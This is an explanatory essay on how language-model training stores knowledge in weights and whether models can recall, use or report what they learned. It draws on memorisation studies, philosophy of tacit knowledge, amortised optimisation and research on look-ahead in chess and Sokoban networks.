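# Can a trained model access what training taught it, and does that learning generalise?

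## Background: what training does and what remains afterwards

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It does this with a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. Software, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It runs the network through trillions of words, and later through many thousands of attempts at set tasks, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so the model uses the same ones to answer every later question.

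Whatever a model has learned must therefore be stored in its weights, which nobody can read like a page of notes. An idealised example is a model that multiplies well although its training text contained many completed multiplications and no explanation of long multiplication. In reality, the web is full of school arithmetic. Can such a model do more than produce answers, for instance describe its method, combine it with other knowledge, or write it out as a procedure that a person could check? If it can't, does it follow that it will fail on types of problem that its training did not cover?

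### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network, starting from random weights, assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Suppose the text reads "17 × 24 = 408" and the network, having processed everything up to the equals sign, gives the token "408" a probability of one in eight. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, also uses the name surprisal for it. Here it comes to three bits; a probability of one half would have brought it down to one. Over a text of T tokens the loss is

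$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t and x_{<t} for everything before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a likelihood to maximise.

A network trained in this way continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, closes much of that gap. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt tasks and shifts its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Few developers publish the details of these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for a family of open models. The figures below are for the version with 7 billion weights that writes out its reasoning.

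| Stage | Material | What becomes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, in one pass | The token that actually came next |
| Further pretraining | 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 billion with many long documents | The token that actually came next |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.27 million example answers with written reasoning, in two passes | The next token of the example answer |
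| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak one | The stronger answer relative to the weaker |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 tasks | Attempts that score above the average for their task |

Other models wrote most of the example answers in the fine-tuning set. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores instead of example answers. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0, and for code it runs tests. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so Ettinger and colleagues had another language model give a score between 0 and 1. The developers of Mellum 2, a smaller model, used only tasks that a program can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the alternative is to train a separate model to do the scoring, and the noise in its scores could swamp the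 signal.

Larger projects combine the same training methods in other ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. The company fine-tuned separate models for mathematics, coding and other fields, trained each further with reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to match their outputs.

### One update, and what it leaves behind

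At bottom every stage repeats one operation:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

New weights equal old weights minus the step size η times the gradient ∇L. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. If a weight is 0.5000, its entry is 2 and the step size is 0.0003, the weight moves to 0.4994. All the other weights move at the same time, each according to its own entry, and the loss on that batch of text falls slightly. Practical methods are more elaborate. Most use a running average of recent gradients, and DeepSeek-V4's developers adopted an optimiser, Muon, that transforms the gradient before applying it.

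For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, the step size peaked at 0.0003 and each update was an average over about 4 million tokens. Pretraining took roughly 1.5 million updates. In any one update, the token "408" would account for about one four-millionth of the average.

After each update, the training software discards the batch. The finished weights are the random starting values plus the sum of all the updates, so they don't show which document moved a given weight or why, and two updates that cancel each other leave no trace. Trott notes that researchers therefore learn little about how a model arrived at its weights by examining only the finished version. Developers can keep separate records, and Ettinger and colleagues released their training data and many intermediate versions of their model. None of this is available to the model while it answers unless someone includes it as text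 in the model's input.

Reinforcement learning discards even more. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, for an average score of 0.25. Ettinger and colleagues weight each attempt by its score minus that average, so every token in the two successes gets a weight of +0.75 and every token in the six failures gets −0.25. Their reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, about the length of a book chapter. Because the whole attempt gets a single score, a pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. All that remains of a failed attempt is a somewhat lower probability that the model will write the same thing again. If all attempts at a problem get the same score, every weight is zero, and the software removes the group because it would change nothing.

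Later training can also overwrite earlier training. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 random 100-bit strings. After 40,000 updates, they replaced the entire set with new strings. After another 40,000, their single-layer networks had learned the new strings and lost the old ones. Yet the networks learned the new set much faster than the original, so the first period had left behind a general ability to store random strings. This is an extreme case because the two sets had nothing in common, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes its sources throughout.

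### Weights and context, forward pass and chain of thought

A model can draw on information in its context as well as its weights. The context is the text the model processes as it answers: the user's question, any documents the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has written so far. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for knowledge that a model holds in its weights and not in its context.

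A model can copy the rule for long multiplication word for word if a user pastes it into the context. If the rule appeared only in the training data, the model has whatever change that text made to the weights, mixed with the changes from everything else. Text in the context is also lost when the conversation closes, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Context windows have grown a great deal but are still small compared with the training data. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens, about one part in 33 million of its pretraining text.

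A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to the probabilities for the next token. The input goes through a fixed number of layers. The software then picks a token from the resulting probabilities and adds it to the context, and the next pass begins. If "408" is a single token, a model that completes "17 × 24 =" with "408" straight away must reach the answer in one pass. It may instead first write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. This intermediate text is a chain of thought, which several studies call thinking. Later passes can use each partial result because it is in the context, and the total amount of computation grows with the length of the text.

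Developers now train models to answer either with or without written reasoning. Olmo 3, for example, has a Think version that writes a reasoning trace before its answer and an Instruct version that skips the trace to save time. The difference matters for any test of what a model knows, because a model that fails in a single forward pass may succeed once it can write out its reasoning.

### The sense in which training compresses

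A model that predicts text better also compresses it better. Arithmetic coding can store each token in about as many bits as its surprisal, so the three-bit "408" from the earlier example would take about three bits of file. The loss over a whole text is then the length of the compressed file, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested compression by language models on images and speech. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the recordings to 30.3%.

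The reverse, building a language model from a compressor, has worked much less well in practice. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives a formal version of the correspondence, which pairs good language models with good monotone compression schemes.

Arithmetic coding loses nothing because the text is recovered using both the model and a compressed file. Training leaves only the model, which is a very incomplete record of the training text. The smaller Olmo 3 has 7 billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its pretraining text is roughly 24 terabytes, assuming the usual four or so characters per token, which is about 1,700 times as much.

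Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model's weights can hold. With ordinary text, a correct output does not prove storage, because a model that gives the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰, for example, may have memorised them or worked them out. Morris and colleagues therefore trained on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so that every sequence carried exactly 704 bits and nothing in it could be worked out. They then computed how many fewer bits it took to encode the sequences with the trained model's help, and counted that reduction as stored information. As they enlarged the dataset, the stored amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

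Their networks had at most about 20 million weights, and other set-ups give different figures. Nguyen and colleagues found 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, but they count only strings that a network reproduces with at least 90% accuracy. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits from a smaller experiment based on the method of Morris and colleagues. The figure also depends on training time. Using invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per weight when they trained the model on each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when they trained it on each fact 100 times.

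Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) recount that result in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* and suspect that all such estimates are too low because earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little. With up to 40,000 exposures per fact, they found that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, their largest set had 49,920 facts, and their count of weights leaves out the table that assigns numbers to each entity, which grows with the data, so their finding is hard to convert into bits per weight. A few bits per weight seems a fair working value, though it is quite uncertain how this carries over to large models.

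At 3.6 bits per weight, the smaller Olmo 3 could store one bit for about every 230 tokens of its pretraining text. DeepSeek-V4, which has far more weights relative to its data, could store one bit for every six tokens. Neither could store anything close to a full copy, so training favours whatever lowers the loss across many examples at once. Consistent with this, Tyler Chang and co-authors, whose work Trott describes, found that small models' predictions first come to resemble the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of longer sequences.

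Morris and colleagues saw the same pressure when they trained models on real text instead of random sequences. The models stored particular passages until they ran out of capacity, and their predictions on unseen text began to improve only after that. The text had been stripped of all duplicates beforehand. Real training sets are never fully deduplicated, and models do retain passages that are repeated often. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which commercial models reproduced much of a *Harry Potter* novel from its opening words.

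Multiplication shows how the storage budget limits the ways a model can learn a single skill. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and each product takes about 20 bits to write down, so a complete table would need about 4.5 million weights at 3.6 bits each, a tiny fraction of a modern model. For six-digit numbers, the table would need about 9 trillion weights, more than five times as many as DeepSeek-V4 has. A model that reliably multiplies six-digit numbers must therefore use something shorter than a table, but we can't tell from this calculation whether it uses the schoolbook rule or a collection of partial tricks.

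## What it means for a model to have access to its knowledge

A model that multiplies six-digit numbers correctly must have some method in its weights, but it may not have access to that method. It might give the right product, fail to find a missing factor when given the product and the other factor, and describe its method incorrectly. "Access" covers at least four separate abilities, and success at one is weak evidence for the others.

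### Four grades of access

A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce that fact under conditions like those in training. Recall means producing an encoded fact when the question's wording or direction differs from the training text. Use means drawing a conclusion that requires both the stored knowledge and something else. Report means correctly stating what training taught the model, or how the model is doing a task.

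Invented examples make better tests because the model can't get the answers from anything else in its training data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on text that repeats the sentence "Maud Tessel designed the lighthouse at Orrin Point" many times, always in that form. The text also contains thousands of worked examples of a made-up operation called glim, such as "3 glim 4 = 10" and "5 glim 2 = 12". The answer is always twice the first number plus the second, but that rule never appears in the text.

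| Grade | Test with the fact | Test with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Complete "Maud Tessel designed the lighthouse at" (Orrin Point) | Complete "3 glim 4 =" (10) |
| Recall | Answer "Who designed the lighthouse at Orrin Point?" (Maud Tessel) | Find the number that gives 10 when "glim 4" follows it (3) |
| Use | Read that Orrin Point is on the island of Sarn, then name an island with a lighthouse by Tessel (Sarn) | Work out how many apples remain when Ana takes 3 from a crate of 5 glim 2 (9) |
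| Report | Say whether it knows of a building by Tessel (yes), and of one by an architect who appears nowhere in its training (no) | State that glim doubles the first number and adds the second |

During these tests, the context contains neither the sentence about Tessel nor any completed glim sum. At the first grade, the test of the skill should also include pairs of numbers that the training text left out, because the model may have memorised the sums in that text. Success on the new pairs shows that the weights hold something more general than a list of sums, but it doesn't show what that is.

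Recalling the fact is different from reporting whether one knows it, though the two can look the same. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, noticed this difference in toddlers, who will agree to something they believe but often can't answer the question "Do you believe that?" Naming Tessel corresponds to agreeing. Saying correctly whether one knows who designed a building is a further ability, and a model that always answers "yes" doesn't have it.

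A model can easily have one grade of access without another. Next-token training raises the probability of "Orrin Point" after the opening of the sentence about Tessel, but it doesn't directly raise the probability of "Maud Tessel" after a mention of the lighthouse. A model may therefore complete the sentence and fail the reversed question, a failure that researchers have measured in real models. It may answer both questions and still not connect Tessel with the island. It may solve the apple problem and be unable to say what glim does. Report doesn't guarantee the other grades either, since a model might state the rule perfectly and still get 7 glim 5 wrong.

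Testers also need to separate answers given with a chain of thought from those given in a single forward pass. A model that first writes out that Tessel designed the lighthouse at Orrin Point only has to combine two sentences in its context. This is often the ability that matters in practice, but it makes for an easier test of whether the model can use what it learned.

### Performance without a stated rule

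Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do things. He argued against the doctrine that practical activities count as intelligent only because inner acts of considering propositions accompany them (quoted in Kremer, *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*). The doctrine leads to a regress. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly, so doing it intelligently would require considering another proposition first, and so on. To avoid the regress, a person must be able to do some things well without first considering a proposition.

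In a later address, also titled *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Snowdon questioned whether the two are really different types of knowledge. The tests for glim don't depend on the answer, because they rely only on the observation that a person or a model can perform well without first consulting a statement of the rule.

Stich's paper is about states that help to cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves, which he calls subdoxastic. His first example is grammar. After a few sample sentences, untrained speakers can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical very consistently, but they can't say how they do it. Another example comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on vision, in which he showed people two patterns of random dots, one to each eye. When the patterns were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to stand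 in front of the rest or behind it. Viewers could report the depth but not the shift that produced it. In a third example, E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they generally couldn't identify any difference between the two.

According to Stich, beliefs have two features that these hidden states lack. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and state them, and their beliefs can combine with almost any other belief to yield new ones. To illustrate the second feature, he supposes that someone's language system stores a grammatical rule, r, and that the person also believes that if r is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The person will not infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but a linguist who holds the same belief and also consciously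 believes r will infer it at once. Stich himself doubted that speakers store grammar as a list of rules, and he used the assumption only to make the contrast clear.

Awareness corresponds roughly to report, and free combination corresponds roughly to use. The match is imperfect because Stich's awareness includes conscious experience, whereas a test of a model's report checks only whether its statements are correct. Stich also had what he called a hunch that awareness and free combination go together for some underlying reason, but he offered no mechanism. If one mechanism supported both, a model's failure to report a rule would be evidence that it couldn't combine the rule with other knowledge either.

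At least in theory, someone can be aware of a principle without reasoning from it. A post on the Philosophy of Brains site that shares the title of Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines a person who is aware of a syntactic principle and ready to affirm it, yet never draws the conclusion about Chomsky. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* goes further and objects to privileging verbal states. It argues that verbal states are less sophisticated than philosophers suppose, that non-verbal states are more sophisticated than they suppose, and that both have an equally good claim to be beliefs.

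The photographs also raise a problem for anyone who tests a model by asking it questions. Some of Hess's subjects might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them. Stich thinks it more natural to say that such a question would lead them to form a new belief than that it would bring an old one to mind. Similarly, a model asked about glim might write out twenty sums, spot the pattern in its own text and then state the rule correctly. It would have found the rule from its outputs, as an outsider could. Its answer would be useful and would correctly state what training taught, but it wouldn't show that the rule was available to the model in any form before it wrote the sums.

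### From rule to skill and from skill to rule

People can also turn knowledge they can state into skill. In John Anderson's 1982 theory of cognitive skill, a beginner holds facts about the task in memory and consults them step by step. With practice, several steps merge into one, and the facts become part of the steps, so the learner no longer has to retrieve them. The learner gets faster and stops rehearsing the rule in words. On this account, a skilled person may once have had full access to their knowledge and lost some of it through practice.

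In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994, online 2010), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith presents her theory of representational redescription, which holds that children first master a task and then recode what they have learned into forms they can use more flexibly. Brook (1998), in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, describes four levels. At level I (implicit), the child can use the knowledge only within the original procedure. At E1, the child can also use it for other tasks in the same domain, but still can't put it into words. The knowledge becomes available to consciousness at E2 and to speech at E3.

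Young children who can count a small set, for example, will count again from the beginning when they see an identical one. They know that "How many?" is a request to count, but they don't recognise that the last number they reach gives the size of the set. Similarly, someone learning a piano piece can at first only play it from start to finish, with little variation. Later they can start in the middle or improvise on it.

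In a block-balancing task, some blocks had hidden weights. Four- and eight-year-olds could balance all the blocks, but children in between rejected some as impossible to balance. Brook explains that the youngest children treated every block as a separate problem, while those in the middle had formed a theory, which some blocks contradicted. The four- and eight-year-olds therefore succeeded using different kinds of knowledge, and a tester who looked only at the scores would miss this. The worse performance between those ages also shows that better access to knowledge can make performance worse for a while.

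### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993), in *The Cognizer's Innards*, applied this theory to neural networks. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Training on examples can give a network a successful mapping from inputs to outputs. The knowledge behind it lies in the connection weights.
2. The weights interweave different aspects of what the network has learned, so in practice no other process can operate on one aspect separately from the rest.
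3. The knowledge therefore has its effect only when the network runs. It is "knowledge in the system" but "not yet knowledge to the system".
4. Error drives the learning. Once the outputs are right, nothing in a standard network leads it to build a second version of its knowledge that other processes could manipulate.
5. People do build such versions after they have mastered a task. A standard network therefore models the first phase of human learning and leaves out the later ones.

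Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed that a fuller model should come to manipulate its own representations without outside prompting, keep the results of earlier learning, and form new structured representations that other processes can use. They suggested, among other things, copying a trained network and removing the least relevant units from the copy. The leaner copy could then be used for new purposes, and the original would remain intact for its old one.

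The psychologist Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, accepted much of this but doubted that new abilities require new stored representations. She imagined a girl, Paloma, who first draws a person slowly, using her concepts of head, arms and legs. With practice the drawing becomes a single fluent routine, and Paloma can no longer connect its parts with those concepts. Later she can again, and when asked to draw a man that doesn't exist, she draws one with a leg missing. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith would say she has stored a recoded version of the routine. In Abrahamsen's account, she has acquired a new process that uses the old concept LEG to find the right place in the old routine. Both explanations fit the drawing, so we can't tell from a flexible performance which form the knowledge has taken. Carassa and Tirassa similarly object that redescription concerns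 how a system uses knowledge rather than how it represents it.

Abrahamsen also says that the interweaving that makes a network's knowledge hard to take apart gives networks their excellent ability to generalise and to withstand damage. The property that helps a network handle new cases could therefore also make it harder for the network to report what it knows. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, likewise warns against exaggerating how tightly such knowledge is tied to its original task. He suggests that a trained pianist will probably be better at organ pedals than someone with no training, although only the hands have practised. Karl Lashley's experiments showed that a rat in a maze learns roughly how to get to the food, not just a sequence of leg movements.

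Dennett disagreed with Clark and Karmiloff-Smith mainly about language. They thought that the capacity for redescription comes first and makes advanced language possible, while he proposed that redescription depends on learning a language. In his account, which he presented as speculation, a child repeats "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" before understanding it, and its habit of commenting on what it does supplies labels it can later store, compare and examine. If he is right, the fourth step is less of an obstacle for a model that writes text, because a sentence in the context is an object that later forward passes can process. The networks Clark and Karmiloff-Smith were writing about could not write text and process it in this way.

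Experiments with small networks give the argument some support. Brook trained networks to count short sequences, to give the total, and to compare two totals, and found some transfer between the tasks. But a companion study using artificial grammars with the same structure but different symbols suggested that positive transfer depended on surface similarity. One would expect this result if the networks had no version of the structure separate from the symbols.

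A later experiment came closer to redescription. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, agrees that standard networks don't explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He describes work with Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activity sets the connection strengths of a network that plays a game. Another network learned to convert the pattern for winning into a pattern for losing. After practice on some games, it could do this for others, so it was transforming a description of a skill rather than relearning the skill. McClelland concedes that Lampinen still did the active part of the process, whereas in Karmiloff-Smith's account children do it themselves.

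### Three hard cases

Each grade of access applies to a particular piece of knowledge, not to the whole person, so a native speaker who can't state the grammar can have a high grade for one piece and a low grade for another. The judgement that a sentence is ungrammatical is an ordinary belief, which the speaker can report and reason from. The speaker can't do either with the rule behind the judgement. The same distinction applies to glim. The apple problem requires only the output of the skill, the number 12. To test use of the rule itself, one could ask whether swapping two different numbers always changes the answer. It does, because 2a + b equals 2b + a only when a and b are the same, but a model that can only produce sums has no direct way to determine this.

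Someone with a skill may explain it wrongly or be unable to explain it at all. A bicycle stays up largely because the rider steers slightly towards the side on which it is falling, but many people who ride well would say they balance by shifting their weight. Their skill still carries over to unfamiliar bicycles, new roads and heavy luggage. However, experienced riders fail to ride a bicycle whose handlebars turn the wheel the opposite way, even when they understand exactly what has changed. So people can ride an ordinary bicycle without being able to state the principle, and being able to state it is not enough to ride the altered one.

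The third case is a model that states a rule correctly but computes its answers another way. Asked about glim, it writes that one doubles the first number and adds the second. Internally, it might add the two numbers and then add the first again, or combine a rough estimate with a memorised pattern for the final digit. All of these methods can give the same outputs. As Abrahamsen notes, a simple network can match the output of a multi-step procedure even though its activity doesn't correspond to the steps. The model's statement then correctly reports what training taught it but misreports how it computes the answer. The definition covers both kinds of report, so an experiment has to specify which one it measures. Researchers have found a language model that described the school method of addition while it added by other means.

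These cases show that people can generalise without being able to report the rule they use. Speakers judge sentences they have never heard, and Julesz's viewers saw depth in random patterns that were new to them, yet neither group could report how. This doesn't show that any particular model does the same, however. The successes are all on new instances of a familiar kind of problem, for which evolution or long practice had prepared these people. Karmiloff-Smith's youngest counters couldn't state their knowledge and couldn't extend it very far either. A model that can't report a rule may therefore generalise broadly or hardly at all, and only tests on new problems can show which.

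### Learned content and the process of discovery

If the model passes every test for glim, including stating the rule, it has access to what it learned. It may still have no access to how training produced that knowledge, such as which sums came first, which wrong rules fitted for a while, or which update finally led to the right rule. Training discards its batches, so the model has no list of these events to consult.

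People are often in the same position. Most adults know that 7 × 8 is 56 but can't remember learning it. Stich has a hunch that awareness and free combination go together, and says that if he inferred it, the premises are well hidden from him. He could report the conclusion, defend it and reason from it without being able to trace its origin. Dennett describes the newly hatched cuckoo that pushes the other eggs out of the nest. Natural selection produced the behaviour, and biologists can explain its advantage, but the chick understands neither the reason for it nor its history.

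A model can easily give a plausible account of its own learning. If asked how it learned glim, it might answer that it studied many worked examples, since people usually learn arithmetic that way. A developer could test whether such an answer reflects the model's training by training one copy on completed sums and another on text that explains the rule, then asking both how they learned it. If both copies give the same answer, it is not evidence that they have access to how they learned. The answers would have to differ in ways that match each copy's training, across many such pairs. A model could fail this test completely and still apply the rule without error, because applying a rule doesn't require remembering how one found it. But it would lack a record of the alternatives that training had already tried, which would be useful if the rule stopped working and the model had to search for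 another.

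## How the results of a search are stored as a direct mapping

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely but leaves no list of the failed attempts. Researchers call this kind of training amortised optimisation because the developer runs a computationally intensive search once, during training, and the model then uses what the search found to answer with little computation. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a large purchase over the years it uses the item.

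### Searching for each answer or learning from solved cases

Direct optimisation means searching afresh for the best answer to each new case:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} U(s,a)$$

Here s is the situation, a is a possible answer, and U(s,a) is a score for how good that answer would be. A conventional chess program, for example, builds a tree of moves and replies from the current position, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and plays the move with the best prospects.

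Amortised optimisation starts from N solved cases, each pairing a situation s_i with its best answer a_i*. Training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss over those pairs:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(s_i),\, a_i^*\big)$$

The loss ℓ measures how far the network's answer f_θ(s_i) is from the solved one. For a new case, the network computes its answer from the situation. U doesn't appear in this formula, so the network can answer without comparing alternatives, and it may not be able to score them if asked.

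Beren Millidge set out this contrast in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post for the AI safety company Conjecture. He notes that the hard part of amortisation is getting the solved cases. Reinforcement learning starts without any and has to rely on scores instead. He says that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best possible answer, while an amortised one would perfectly predict the kind of answer in its training data. If those data contain no good solution to a problem, fitting them more closely won't produce one.

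The idea is older than current language models. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) described algorithms for probabilistic reasoning that do computation in advance so that later questions take little time to answer. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) tested whether people do something similar. They pointed out that most standard algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice as much computation as answering it once.

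In the first experiment, 146 participants saw a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if the officer's superior defects, and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. The easier question gave the choices of two junior officers and asked about their superior. The harder question asked about the general at the top, and answering the easier question first was a useful step towards answering it. When people saw the easier question first, their answers to the two questions were modestly correlated (0.28). When they saw the harder question first, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, seeing the easier question first also made people faster at the harder one.

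In this account, a stored answer stays separate, and a person can combine it with other answers. Training a network also reuses solved cases, but it merges the lessons from all of them into one set of weights.

### An example with step counts

In this invented example, a courier has six parcels to deliver in a town with many one-way streets, and wants the shortest route. The six stops have 720 possible orders. If scoring one order counts as one step, direct search takes 720 steps every morning.

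A developer could instead solve 1,000 past mornings by search, at a cost of 720,000 steps, and spend the equivalent of another 280,000 steps fitting a network to the solutions. The network then needs 20 steps per morning. Amortisation becomes cheaper once the saving of 700 steps per morning has repaid the million steps spent in advance:

$$n > \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{720-20} \approx 1{,}428.6$$

| Mornings served | Total steps with direct search | Total steps with the network |
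|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72,000 | 1,002,000 |
| 1,429 | 1,028,880 | 1,028,580 |
| 10,000 | 7,200,000 | 1,200,000 |

Suppose a bridge closes, and a trip that used to be 2 kilometres becomes 40. Direct search, given the new distance, still takes 720 steps and still finds the shortest route. The network still takes 20 steps, but none of its solved cases contained a distance like this, so it may well send the courier on the 40-kilometre trip. If a seventh parcel arrives, direct search needs 5,040 steps, while a network built for six stops cannot take the extra one as input. Direct search depends on U, however, so it will also choose a bad route if nobody corrects the distance.

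The developer's search scored 719 other orders for each solved morning, but the training pairs included none of them, so the network was never trained on which order came second or how much worse it scored. Even on an ordinary morning, its route may be slightly longer than the one a full search would find. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) calls this kind of shortfall the amortisation gap and proposes narrowing it by having the model refine its first estimate over several rounds.

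### Chess without search

Strong chess programs had long relied on search, so chess offers a large-scale test. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took about 530 million positions from 10 million online games. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days.

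They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimate for any position and move. To choose a move, the player applies the network to every legal move and takes the one with the highest predicted value:

$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a \in \text{legal}} \hat{Q}_\theta(s,a)$$

This still takes an argmax, but only over the moves available now, so any knowledge of what might happen later has to come from the weights.

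The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since games soon reach positions that no one has played before. In a separate test, the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from a position in the training set. Stockfish solved 99.8% with the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had used to produce the training data. In a tournament between programs, the network rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711.

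The network's online rating against other programs was 2299, far below its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games but programs keep playing, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

Some of its failures came from information missing from the training data. The network's input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. The data also gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. In completely won positions, the network therefore sometimes switched between winning plans and could even fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%. Their player therefore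 still used some search, but only in games it was already winning.

On average, the network took 57 milliseconds per position and Stockfish took 1,525. At that rate, the network would have to play about 520 million positions to save as much time as Stockfish spent on the training data, not counting the time needed to train the network. The network is also a weaker player than Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues also found that, with equal amounts of data, a small network trained only on Stockfish's best moves rated about 250 points below one trained on Stockfish's estimates for all legal moves. They think this is largely because the first network never saw how good the other moves were. A developer can therefore preserve some information about rejected alternatives by including it in the training target. But even the richer data contained only Stockfish's final estimates, not the continuations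 it examined to reach them.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network trained on the results of search might still learn to do some searching itself, if that is a good way to predict the results. In its post, Conjecture raises this possibility but doubts that current networks could do it powerfully, because a forward pass has a fixed length and can't branch and backtrack as a tree search does.

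Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with search. Leela's network is trained to predict how often the search explored each move. They switched the search off and studied the network alone, on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

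In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The network has a set of internal numbers for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much the probability the network assigned to the correct first move fell. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's second move would land. In the tenth layer, the average drop was enough to take a move from a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds. A simple classifier could also identify the player's second move from the internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

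These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position, and their experiments don't show it comparing several lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extends this work and reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though this varies greatly between positions.

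Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planning in a network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, with no search program to imitate. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. For every square, simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal numbers whether the network would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, which the network extended from both ends and sometimes revised when a route was blocked. Changing these internal plans changed the network's behaviour. The network processes its input several times before each move, and it played better when given extra rounds.

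So amortised training can leave a network with more than stored reactions. But a network can find an answer internally and still output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted each of Leela's intermediate layers into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move and the final output didn't. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was still at work there. The part of the network that predicts who will win also rated the correct move above the chosen one in 97% of these puzzles.

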